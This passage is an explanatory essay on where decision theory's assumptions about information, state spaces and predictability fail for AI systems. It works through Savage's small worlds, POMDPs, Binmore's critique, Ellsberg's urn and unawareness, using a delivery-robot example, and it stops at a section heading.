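# Where decision theory's assumptions about information and predictability fail for AI systems

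## What decision theory assumes about information and predictability

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose among options when it is uncertain what each will lead to. Its central rule, to maximise expected utility, goes back to eighteenth-century arguments about the value of gambles. In the twentieth century Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and Leonard Savage derived the rule from axioms about consistent preference. Economists use it to model consumers, and much AI research uses it to design systems that assign probabilities to possible states of their surroundings and pick the action with the best expected result.

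Decision theory's rule for choosing an action applies only after someone has specified what might be the case, how likely each possibility is, and what each action would do. An AI system working in a building or on a road will sooner or later meet something that nobody specified. Its designers would like it to notice, by looking in the right place, thinking for longer or calling a person. But if the system uses the same incomplete model to decide where to look, the gaps in that model may lead it to miss what it most needs to see. How serious this problem is depends on what decision theory assumes. It does not assume perfect information, although critics often complain that it does.

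### Acts, states, outcomes and expected utility

Suppose a delivery robot has to reach the far side of a building. It can take a short route through a door, or a long route that avoids the door. These are its *acts*. The door may be open or shut, and this is the *state* of the world, which the robot doesn't control and which determines what each act leads to. The *outcome* is what happens in the end, such as a quick delivery, or a wasted trip and a detour. Savage introduced this division in 1954, and it is now standard. In his formal version, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

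| | Door open (probability 0.7) | Door shut (probability 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Door route | 10 | −5 |
| Long route | 4 | 4 |

The numbers in the cells are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is by the agent's standards (for a robot, the standards its designers gave it). The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities over the states, with the probabilities as weights:

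EU(act) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the act in that state)

For the door route this gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. The long route gives 4 whether or not the door is open. So the robot should try the door, and the same holds for any probability above 0.6 that the door is open.

That threshold also shows what the utilities mean. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring how much an agent values a middling outcome by finding a gamble between a better and a worse outcome that the agent considers equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains this method with a choice of holidays. Here the long route has a utility of 4 because the robot is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome and a 0.4 chance of the worst. Doubling every number in the table and adding 1 would not change any choice, because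 only the relative distances between utilities matter.

### Four conditions the rule does not need

The complaint about perfect information understandably comes from economic man, a figure economists long worked with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to work out which is best. Expected utility is part of that tradition, and critics often attack it together with economic man. They also tend to conflate four separate conditions.

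Perfect information is a term from game theory. A game has it when every player has seen every earlier move, as in chess.

Players have complete information when all of them know what each can do and what every result is worth to each player. In a footnote to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) warned readers not to confuse this with perfect information. The prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects decide at the same moment whether to betray each other, shows the difference. Both suspects know all the payoffs, so EconPort's *The difference between Complete and Incomplete Information*, a page from an online economics handbook, classes both it and chess as games of complete information. But neither suspect sees the other's move, so the information is imperfect. Harsanyi's example of incomplete information was a price war between two firms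 that do not know each other's costs.

Full observability, a term from planning and control, means that the agent can see the whole current state of its environment. Under partial observability, the agent sees only part of the state and must infer the rest.

Certainty means that each act has one possible outcome and the agent knows what it is. A robot with excellent cameras and slippery wheels has full observability without certainty, because it can see where it is but can't be sure where a turn will take it. A robot with reliable wheels and no cameras may know exactly what a left turn would do from any given spot but not know which spot it is on.

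Standard decision theory does not generally require certainty, full observability, perfect information or complete information. It averages over states because the agent is uncertain which one holds. An agent that cannot see the current state can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and it can treat a rival's hidden move the same way. Incomplete information seems harder to handle, because each player must guess what the other guesses about the first player's guesses, without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress with a method that game theorists still use. In a game between two firms, for example, he would add a lottery before play that determines each firm's costs and how much each firm learns about its rival. Both firms know the odds, but each sees only its own part of the result. The new game has complete information because both firms know its rules, and they are uncertain only about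 a chance event that they did not fully see.

The players' uncertainty about the rules is now uncertainty about the outcome of a lottery, which they can handle with probabilities. To do this, they must have a list of every outcome the lottery could have produced and a probability for each.

### What the rule does need

Stated generally, expected utility requires four things:

- a complete list of the acts open to the agent and of the states that bear on their results;
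- probabilities over those states;
- a known link from acts to outcomes, which in a repeated problem must stay the same or change in a way that the model describes;
- computation that costs nothing.

The list of states, or *state space*, consists of all the situations that the agent's model treats as possible. The states must be mutually exclusive and together cover every case. Savage wanted each to describe the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Richard Bradley, who quotes that phrase in the chapter *Decision Problems*, points out that real agents cannot come close to this, and that an agent that tried would run out of time before it chose anything. A useful table leaves most things out. Bradley's test for including a feature is whether the choice is sensitive to it. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, should consider rain and can ignore dust storms on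 Mars. But somebody has to apply this test before there is any table to calculate with, using a sense of relevance that the calculation does not supply. Where nobody can produce the table, Bradley says, the theory is "not false but inapplicable". Savage called a problem with coarsely described states and outcomes, which any usable table contains, a *small world*. He designed his theory for the grand world, where the descriptions leave out nothing that matters to the agent, and argued that it also applies to a small world that resembles the grand one closely enough. How far that argument extends is still disputed.

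Leaving a possibility out of a decision model is different from giving it a low probability. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the decision without more evidence or reflection. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.001 to a wet floor behind the door is aware of it, and if a fall would be bad enough, even that small probability can change the robot's choice. If the robot's model doesn't include a wet floor, the robot is unaware of the possibility, and the harm from slipping can't affect its choice, however large that harm would be. An agent can also be unaware of an available act. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a person who walks along the highway because the nicer route through the park never comes to mind.

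It also matters whose list of possible states is used, and the formal theory does not settle this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the state space could contain every logical possibility, whatever an outside modeller recognises, or only what the decision-maker recognises. If the aim is to describe the agent's own reasoning, the decision-maker's list is the natural choice. For an AI system, this means that a possibility its engineers know about does not help unless it is represented in whatever the system computes with.

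Formally, decision theory doesn't require anyone to measure frequencies before assigning probabilities. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms chooses as if they had a single probability function over the states and a utility function over the outcomes, and maximised expected utility. But the axioms guarantee only consistency. If the door is really open one day in ten, a robot that assigns 0.7 breaks no axiom, yet it calculates an expected utility of 5.5 for the door route and gets −3.5 on average. Experience may not correct the error quickly. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) notes that Savage's approach guarantees that choices stay coherent as evidence comes in, but not that the agent learns fast.

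Savage's version also requires that the probability of a state not depend on the act. Insurance is the standard problem case, because people who buy fire insurance may become careless, which makes a fire more likely. Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 drops this condition. It also requires only a probability for each outcome given the act, whereas in Savage's theory the state and the act together determine the outcome. This weaker requirement is Bradley's main reason for preferring Jeffrey's framework, but the agent still needs to identify the possible outcomes and know how its acts bear on them.

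When the same problem recurs, the link also has to hold over time. The assumption about predictability is still weaker than it sounds, because the world may be random and may change, provided that the model describes the randomness and the change. For example, a door that a porter locks every evening causes no difficulty if the model includes the time of day. A new security policy that locks the door on random afternoons causes difficulty if the model cannot represent a change of policy.

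People most easily overlook decision theory's assumption that computation is free, because the formulas contain no term for its cost. An ideal agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Schwarz offers the reader £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, with ten seconds to answer. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that the reader accepts, so an ideal agent would be sure of it at once. Savage noted that an agent who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if computing it cost more than the prize. He suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would run into paradox, but could not prove it.

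Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Schwarz defends the rule on the grounds that it specifies only which act to choose, not how the agent arrives at it. Habits, plans and rules of thumb may pick the best act with little computation, and an agent that stopped to calculate at every step would usually do worse. Bossaerts and colleagues reject this "as if" defence. If an agent's choices always agree with the solution to an intractable problem, they argue, then the agent has somehow solved it, so the problem was not intractable. The number of options does grow fast. Ten goods in a shop make 1,024 possible baskets and more than half a million pairs of baskets to compare, and a typical American supermarket stocks over 40,000 items. Their argument seems right against anyone who thinks that a real agent could match the ideal everywhere. But it doesn't refute Schwarz's more modest point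 that a habit that takes little computation can match the ideal in the situations the agent usually meets, though there is no assurance that it will do so in unusual ones.

### Risk and uncertainty

In economics, discussions of these limits often start from a distinction Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight reserved *risk* for cases where the distribution of results in a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fire insurance. In cases of *uncertainty*, no such distribution is available, usually because the situation is too unlike any other to be grouped with it.

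The robot faces risk if its figure of 0.7 comes from a year of door records, and uncertainty if the figure is a designer's hunch about a new building. The table is the same in both cases, and Savage's theory gives the same answer. Knight partly agreed. He thought the difference did not affect how people act in a single decision, because they turn their opinions into something like odds and act on them.

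Others think a single probability is too precise for weak evidence, and would use a set of probability functions instead. Suppose the designer can only place the probability between 0.5 and 0.8. The expected utility of the door route then ranges from 2.5 to 7. Because the long route's utility of 4 falls within that range, maximizing expected utility doesn't settle which route to take. A cautious supplementary rule compares acts by their lowest expected utility in the set, which favors the long route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several such rules and the objections to them, including that the cautious rule ignores everything except the worst case.

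None of this changes the state space. Under Knightian uncertainty, the agent knows what the possibilities are but lacks good odds for them. Knight did allow, "for completeness", for events so unexpected that failing to foresee them could hardly be called an error of judgement. Sets of probabilities don't help with such events, because every function in the set is defined over the same list of possibilities.

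### Markov decision processes and partial observability

A robot makes many choices in a row, and each changes the situation in which it makes the next. The usual formal model for this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four items: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The best achievable value of a state, V*, satisfies

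V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ]

with the sum running over every possible next state s′. This is expected utility again, applied at each step to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent ends up.

The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. This greatly simplifies the model. With 100 possible states, there are 100^10 possible ten-step histories. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, a table of 10,000 numbers for each action is enough to calculate the probability of any of these histories, given its starting state and the actions taken.

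An MDP allows any amount of doubt about what an action will do and none about where the agent is now. The *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, relaxes that one assumption. It adds a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′. Since the agent no longer sees the state, it keeps a *belief state* b, which is a probability for every state on the list, and revises it after each action and observation:

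b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over the states s that the agent might have been in before it acted. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the updating with a corridor of four cells, where the third cell is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot starts with equal belief in each of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. It now assigns probability 0.10 to the first cell, 0.45 to the second and 0.45 to the fourth. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot can infer roughly where it is without seeing anything distinctive, because it has a model of how its moves turn out and what it would see at the goal.

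Kaelbling and colleagues pose the planning problem as one in which the agent is "given a complete and correct model" of how the world works. A POMDP therefore allows the agent's observations to be incomplete or noisy, but still assumes that the agent has a complete list of states and knows both the dynamics and how reliable its sensors are. The update formula only moves probability among the states in S, so no observation can shift any to a state outside S.

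### Looking at the door, and what attention means

Now suppose the delivery robot can look at the door before it chooses, without using time or battery. With probability 0.7 it will see an open door and go through, for a utility of 10. With probability 0.3 it will see a shut door and take the long route, for a utility of 4. Its expected utility before it looks is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Without the look, the best it could do was 5.5, so looking is worth 2.7. If looking does use time or battery, the robot should still be willing to look as long as this lowers its utility by no more than 2.7.

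Looking helps only when it changes what the robot does. If the robot were already sure that the door was open, looking would be worth nothing. Looking is worth the most, 3.6, when the probability that the door is open is 0.6 and the two routes have equal expected value. It is worth less with a poor sensor. If the camera is right only 80% of the time, the robot can expect 6.82 by following it, and the look is worth 1.32. A POMDP needs no separate rule for valuing information. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, and that the best policy weighs stopping to read a sign on the same scale as stepping forward. The general theory of the value of information builds on the same calculation.

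Here, *attention* means the allocation of a limited supply of observation, computation or human review. In AI, the word is better known as the name of a mathematical operation in transformers, the type of neural network that most language models use. As the network computes an output, this operation sets how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of every other part. A system built on a transformer may also have to decide whether to open another file, reason for ten more minutes or wake an engineer, but the attention operation does not make those decisions.

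The robot's look at the door is attention as observation, whereas choosing between leaving now and spending another second on its route plan would be attention as computation. Schwarz describes AI systems with a "meta-decision process" for such choices, which sets how precise the calculation is and spends more effort when more is at stake. This process is unnecessary under the ideal theory, which assumes that computation takes no time or effort. A designer who wants a system to manage its own thinking has therefore already given up that assumption, one of the theory's four.

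Suppose the robot can request human review by calling a supervisor who sees the door on a monitor. The robot calculates that a call is worth 2.7, the same as its own free look, minus the cost of the supervisor's time. The supervisor may also know that a cleaner has just mopped the floor behind the door. The robot's figure leaves out the value of that information because it comes from a table with only two states, open and shut.

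## Savage's small worlds and the dispute over how far his theory reaches

The delivery robot's two-state table is a small world in Savage's sense. Savage proved a theorem about agents whose choices are consistent, and economists now apply it to almost every kind of decision. He was unsure how to tell when a small world is good enough to base a decision on, and later writers disagree about how much his uncertainty matters.

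### What the theorem proves

In *Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972), Savage infers people's probabilities from their choices. In his example, someone takes a brown egg and a white egg out of the icebox. An observer offers the person a dollar for picking an egg that turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones in any case, so that only the dollar depends on the choice. If the person picks the brown egg, Savage takes this to mean that they think it more likely to be good. He preferred this test to asking people how confident they feel, because he wanted a definition of probability connected to how people act.

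One such choice shows which of two events the person considers more probable, but not how probable either is. Savage derives numerical probabilities from seven postulates about preference. One requires that the person can rank any two acts and that the rankings never run in a circle. Another requires that the choice of egg not depend on whether the prize is a dollar or a penny. A more technical postulate lets the person divide the world into events as improbable as desired. Savage defends it with the example of a coin. After enough tosses, any particular sequence of heads and tails is so unlikely that adding it to one side of a bet would not change which side the person prefers.

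If a person's preferences satisfy all seven, then there is exactly one probability measure P, and one utility function U apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the person prefers act f to act g exactly when

EU(f) > EU(g)

with both expected utilities calculated from P and U. The preferences come first in this argument, and the mathematician reads P and U off them. Someone who obeys the postulates need never have thought of a number.

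Most of the criticism targets the postulate that expresses what Savage called the *sure-thing principle*. Suppose a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property, and he thinks the coming presidential election will affect its value. If he would buy it knowing that the Republican would win, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat would win, then he should buy it without knowing who will win. Formally, when two acts have the same outcome in some states, only the other states should affect the choice between them. For example, suppose one ticket pays $10 if the Republican wins, another pays $10 if the Democrat wins, and both pay the same amount if a third candidate wins. Raising that shared amount from nothing to $10 should not change which ticket anyone prefers. Savage thought that people accept this principle more readily than any other principle of decision outside logic, except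 perhaps the requirement that preferences form a ranking.

Savage used the postulates mainly to check his own decisions for consistency. One of his examples is a person who considers all 32 sequences of five coin tosses equally likely, but also considers four or five heads more likely than heads on the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because six of the 32 sequences have four or five heads and eight begin with two heads. Most people would keep the equal sequences and drop the other opinion, but the postulates give no reason to prefer that repair to any other. Savage listed this as a defect. People feel sure of some probabilities and unsure of others, and he knew of no way to represent the difference precisely.

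### An omelette and two proverbs

Savage's best-known example of a decision table is about making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth lies beside it and will go to waste if nobody uses it.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
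| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

The saucer is a way of buying information. For the price of some washing-up, the cook sees the egg before risking the other five.

Savage considered two objections to the table. First, the cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette. Savage answered that the table then needs four states, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. Second, if the omelette is ruined, the cook has to decide what to do about breakfast. In that case the acts should be plans, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it goes wrong. Both repairs work, and both make the table bigger. If the cook keeps making them, the gradually expanding problem becomes a single choice among complete plans for the rest of the cook's life.

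Savage associated this way of thinking with the proverb "Look before you leap", and contrasted it with another, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Planning every act in advance quickly becomes impossible. Suppose an agent acts ten times, with two options each time, and sees one of two results after each act. A complete plan names an act for every sequence of results that could precede it. There are 1,023 such sequences, so there are 2^1023 plans, a number with 308 digits. A planner can often avoid listing them by working backward from the last choice, but only if the problem has a convenient structure, as a Markov decision process does.

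Savage wrote that it would be "utterly ridiculous" to settle one's whole life this way, because the task is far beyond human powers. He added that nobody could plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way either, even with the states and acts cut down as far as is reasonable. In the book, "utterly ridiculous" refers to planning a whole life, but critics often apply it more widely. For example, *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) presents it as his verdict on treating any problem of real ignorance in these terms. Savage went straight on to defend looking before leaping as the right thing to study. He argued that crossing bridges when one comes to them means artificially confining attention to a world so small that one can look before leaping there.

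In Savage's account, a person makes a small world by deciding what to leave out. Savage could not state criteria for doing this well. He thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience, and was somewhat reassured that people largely agree about it in practice.

### Consistent choices and wrong probabilities

In a later chapter, Savage tried to work out when a small world can safely stand in for the grand one. In his example, a man named Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep a thousand dollars. The convertible is worth more if Jones gets the long holiday somewhere warm that he hopes for, and either car is a bad purchase if someone in the family is about to fall ill. The small world treats each option as leading to a certain outcome, but in the larger world that outcome is itself an act with uncertain results.

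The delivery robot's table has the same feature. A small world, as Savage defines it, groups states together without deleting any. "Door open" covers days when the floor behind the door is dry and days when a cleaner has just mopped it. Suppose the floor is wet on one open-door day in ten, and a fall has a utility of −20. The entry for going through an open door should then be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. The door route as a whole is worth 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−5) = 3.4, less than the 4 from the long route. A designer who knew about the mopping could write 7 in the cell, and the two-state table would give the right answer without mentioning floors. With 10 in the cell, the robot's choices are just as consistent, but it takes the wrong route.

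Savage also found a subtler problem. A small world can satisfy all his postulates and still yield probabilities that differ from the person's probabilities in the grand world. Suppose Jones thinks a warm summer is as likely as not, and values a convertible at 2 in a warm summer and 1 in a cool one. A ticket that wins a convertible if the summer is warm is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 to him. A raffle ticket that wins one with probability p, whatever the weather, is worth 1.5p. He is indifferent between them when p is 2/3. An observer who treats the convertible as a prize of fixed value will conclude that Jones gives a warm summer a probability of 2/3, when he gives it 1/2. Checking Jones's choices for consistency would not reveal the error, because they are consistent.

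Savage felt that people were unlikely to be misled by such a case, but he could not find a usable test for it, because the condition that rules it out seemed impossible to verify "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Satisfying the axioms within a decision model is therefore poor evidence that the model's probabilities are right.

### Binmore's argument

The economist Ken Binmore thinks his profession has forgotten Savage's restriction. His book *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) argues against Bayesianism, the view that a rational person always starts with a probability for everything (a *prior*), revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and maximises expected utility. The belief update in a POMDP is an instance of Bayes' rule. Binmore compares Bayesians to people who apply Euclid's geometry to the whole Earth. The angles of a triangle marked out in a field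 add up to 180 degrees, as nearly as anyone can measure, but those of a triangle drawn across a continent add up to more.

Binmore starts from the point that Savage's axioms guarantee consistency but not accuracy. A roulette player who feels lucky may bet consistently on probabilities that have nothing to do with the wheel. *Rationality of Belief*, a paper on what makes a belief reasonable, gives the example of a graduate student who is certain of being among the best economists in the world and acts accordingly. This student can also satisfy the axioms. Consistency is also not obviously worth every sacrifice. Binmore points out that quantum theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, but physicists keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain.

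According to Binmore, Savage cared about consistency because it gives people a way to test their gut feelings. Suppose Alice, the decision-maker in Binmore's examples, puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.4. She also thinks the barometer is as likely to fall overnight as not, and she would put the chance of rain at 0.8 if it fell and 0.3 if it did not. Those answers imply a present probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so she has to change at least one of these estimates, and in deciding what to change she uses things she knew but had not thought about. When the French economist Maurice Allais put a set of choices to Savage in Paris, Savage's answers turned out to be inconsistent, and he revised them in much the same way.

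On Binmore's reading, Alice must do this for every course that future events might take. Once she has, all the opinions she might come to hold are consistent, and a single prior reproduces them through Bayes' rule. The rule is then only a book-keeping device that saves her from remembering each opinion separately. Alice works out these later opinions before her prior, whereas Bayesians usually start with the prior and calculate the later opinions from it. Her prior has value only because of the thought that went into those opinions.

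In a large world, Alice cannot finish thinking through all the evidence she might see. Thirty yes-or-no pieces of evidence already give more than a billion combinations, and in science nobody can even say what the evidence might be. Binmore says no one would argue that Newton should have considered the possibility that a photon can be in two places at once. If something happens whose implications Alice has not explored, she would be foolish not to think again. Once she does, there is no reason her new opinions should match the result of applying Bayes' rule to her old ones. For example, she may have thought E more likely than F and now sensibly think the reverse.

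This argument shows that the justification for Bayesian calculation no longer applies in a large world, but Binmore doesn't claim that the calculations will turn out badly there, and the argument doesn't show it. He considers Bayesian decision theory at least as good a modelling tool as any other, and he doesn't object to statisticians who choose a prior because similar priors have worked in similar problems. They can defend that choice by its track record, without the axioms. An AI system's designers could defend its probabilities in the same way, as long as the problems it will meet resemble the ones in which the model did well.

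Brighton and Gigerenzer use two engineering problems to illustrate what changes outside small worlds. A manufacturer who wants to make a soup can from as little tin as possible can work out the best shape by geometry, and can then safely say that no other design uses less. An aircraft manufacturer can't say that its flight control system is optimal, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain. Engineers still use a good deal of mathematics to design flight control systems that work.

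### Why Binmore exempts games

In a footnote, Binmore exempts game theory from his criticism, saying that a game is a small world "almost by definition". This seems odd at first, since Savage named chess as something nobody could play by looking before every leap. It also fits poorly with Binmore's earlier paper *Making decisions in large worlds*, which defines a world as small if it is always feasible to look before leaping.

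Calling a world small can mean that a complete list of its possibilities exists, or that someone could work through that list. Chess is small only in the first sense. Its rules determine every legal position and move, but there are far too many positions for anyone to examine in advance.

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without working through every possible game. They examine some continuations and estimate the value of the rest. The difficulty Savage saw in chess was a shortage of computation, and good approximations have gone a long way towards overcoming it. That success is evidence of what a machine can do when the rules supply a complete list of states, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine whose list has gaps. If a robot plays on a real board, a sleeve may knock over a bishop, or a child may walk off with a pawn. The rules of chess have no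 state for either event, and the robot's skill at chess gives little reason to expect it to notice.

### Decision theory as a benchmark, and as an analogy

In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use data and predictions, defends the theory as a benchmark, without claiming that it describes anyone. The researcher writes down the acts, states, probabilities and utilities, calculates how well an ideal agent would do, and compares real decisions with that upper limit. The same calculation can measure the value of a chart or an explanation by comparing how well the ideal agent does with and without it. If nobody knows the right utility function, the researcher can try several.

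She also argues that there is no neutral alternative, because anyone who calls a decision good or bad has assumed some goal and some set of possibilities. Writing these assumptions down lets other people object to them. She and her colleagues found that many papers on AI-assisted decisions judge the decisions without clearly defining what the participants were supposed to achieve. In the comments, a reader who had helped to schedule salmon fishing in British Columbia makes a similar point. Someone at a meeting had called the model worthless because its population figures were so uncertain, but the reader argues that managers without a model would have been guessing about even more. Another commenter replies that a model built on a few noisy data points is not much better than a vague guess and can easily make people overconfident.

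Hullman concedes too much when she agrees with critics that decision theory assumes complete information. The theory requires only a complete list of states and acts, and this distinction matters for her upper limit. If the delivery robot can check the door without penalty, the best average its table allows is 8.2. Suppose the table omits an act, asking the supervisor to unlock a shut door from her desk. A robot that did this would average close to 10. An upper limit calculated from a small world holds only for agents confined to it, and a person who knows something the model omits may do better than "ideal". Hullman's case for writing the assumptions down still holds, since an omission is much easier to find in a table than in someone's intuition.

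The statistician Glenn Shafer gives the theory a more modest role. In *Savage Revisited* (1986), he argues that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different argument is better. Shafer also argues that the case for obeying Savage's postulates relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted, so Savage could not dismiss the evidence that people violate them.

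Shafer's view suggests asking, for any particular model, how closely the situation resembles a casino. A casino's games have a fixed list of results, odds that stay the same from night to night, and payoffs that both sides know beforehand. A company insuring ten thousand similar houses is in a fairly similar position. The analogy is weaker for a robot on its first day in a new building, and the calculation is most likely to mislead in the respects where the analogy is weak. Unlike Binmore's division into small and large worlds, this comparison allows for degrees.

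### The Ellsberg urn and the maxmin rule

Other theorists accepted that the axioms were too strong and tried to weaken them. Much of this work goes back to an example that Daniel Ellsberg published in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100. People choose first between bets I and II, then between III and IV.

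| Bet | Wins on | Expected utility if black and yellow are equally likely | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| II | black | 0.33 | 0 |
| III | red or yellow | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| IV | black or yellow | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the table, $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, so a bet's expected utility is its probability of winning. Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No probabilities fit both preferences. If r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow, preferring I to II requires r > b, but preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, because III and IV are the same bets as I and II with $100 added if the ball is yellow.

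Ellsberg was reporting answers to hypothetical questions, many of them from colleagues, and had run no controlled experiment. But several colleagues who had been committed to the axioms thought the matter over and decided to keep the preferences that violated them. Savage himself was among them when Ellsberg last tested him, and Ellsberg admitted he was reluctant to try again. Many later experiments have found the same pattern. But Binmore reports that he and others found little of it in experiments that gave subjects less reason to suspect the experimenter of fixing the draw, so distrust may explain some of the effect.

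What people seem to dislike is ambiguity, which for Ellsberg means having too little reliable information to trust any one set of probabilities. The urn's description does not single out a probability for black. It allows anything from 0 to 2/3, with yellow making up the difference. The *maxmin rule* is the cautious rule that favoured the robot's long route. It gives each act its lowest expected utility over the whole set of probability functions, C:

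J(f) = min over P in C of EU(f), with EU calculated from P

In the last column of the table, bet II scores 0 because all 60 balls of uncertain color may be yellow, and bet III scores 0.33 because they may all be black. The rule therefore ranks I above II and IV above III, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* gave this rule its own axioms in 1989. In the standard theory, an agent who prefers f to g must still prefer f when a coin toss may replace either one with the same third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler's main change is to require this only when the third act has the same outcome in every state, because mixing with other acts can remove ambiguity. For example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lowest expected utility of 0. But if a fair coin decides which of the two bets to hold, the chance of winning is exactly 1/3, whatever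 the urn contains.

The rule is very cautious. Take away all but one of the red balls, and it still prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, because the other 60 balls might all be yellow. Ellsberg did not recommend going so far, since it ignores whatever evidence the person does have. He proposed a weighted average:

ρ × (expected utility by one's best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility)

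where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. Any ρ below 1 produces the common pattern of choices. With ρ at one half, the person would switch from red to black once fewer than 15 red balls were left. Ellsberg also imagined what a defender of Savage would say: the best estimate already takes the bad possibilities into account, so the rule counts them twice. His conservative decision-maker replies that an estimate with so little behind it is good enough for betting pennies, and that at higher stakes it makes sense to ask how bad things could reasonably get.

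That caution concerns only the probabilities, and Gilboa and Schmeidler still take the list of states as given. Suppose somebody has slipped 45 green balls into the urn. The real chance of winning bet IV is now 60 in 135, or 0.44, although the worst case under the maxmin rule was 0.67. Enlarging C does not help as long as every function in it gives green a probability of zero. A careful bettor could add a state for "any other colour", which is easy here because the bets pay nothing on green. A robot's designers would find it harder to add "anything else behind the door", because they would have no particular outcome to enter in the table.

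Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, distinguishes these problems. She uses *ambiguity* for the lack of a single probability function over the states, and *state space uncertainty* for when the agent's list of states is incomplete, so that something unforeseen can happen. The maxmin rule deals with ambiguity, while formal models of unawareness, a separate line of research, try to deal with state space uncertainty.

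Binmore proposes that once a gap is found, the agent should add the new event to its list and use the old events to bound the new event's probability. The lower bound is the probability of the largest old event inside the new one, and the upper bound is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. The robot's designers could try this after its first fall. "Door open and floor wet" lies inside "door open", which has a probability of 0.7, and contains no old event except the impossible one, so its probability is between 0 and 0.7. But the designers can't calculate even these bounds until somebody thinks of wet floors, which may not happen until the robot falls.

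## What theory shows about missing possibilities, wrong models and changing environments

The robot's designers are unaware of wet floors until the robot falls. *Unawareness*, a survey by Schipper (2014), describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. A decision model can also fail because it includes every event that occurs but no correct hypothesis about how often each one occurs, or because it starts out correct and becomes wrong when the world changes. Theorists have results on all three failures and have proposed some repairs.

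### Unawareness and probability zero

Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplication, so an agent will raise a low probability when supporting evidence arrives but can never raise a probability of zero. Being unaware of a possibility can lead to different choices than giving it probability zero, even though probability zero may seem a natural way to represent unawareness. A robot that is certain the floor is dry would accept a bet on a dry floor at any odds, whereas a robot that is unaware of wet floors has no view about dry ones either.

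Schipper (2009) gives a test, based on an agent's preferences, that distinguishes being unaware of an event from giving it probability zero. An event is *null* for an agent if changing what an act yields in that event never changes the agent's preferences. An agent is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null for it. If the agent is aware of the event but gives it probability zero, the event is null but its negation is not.

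### Why ordinary state spaces leave no room for unawareness

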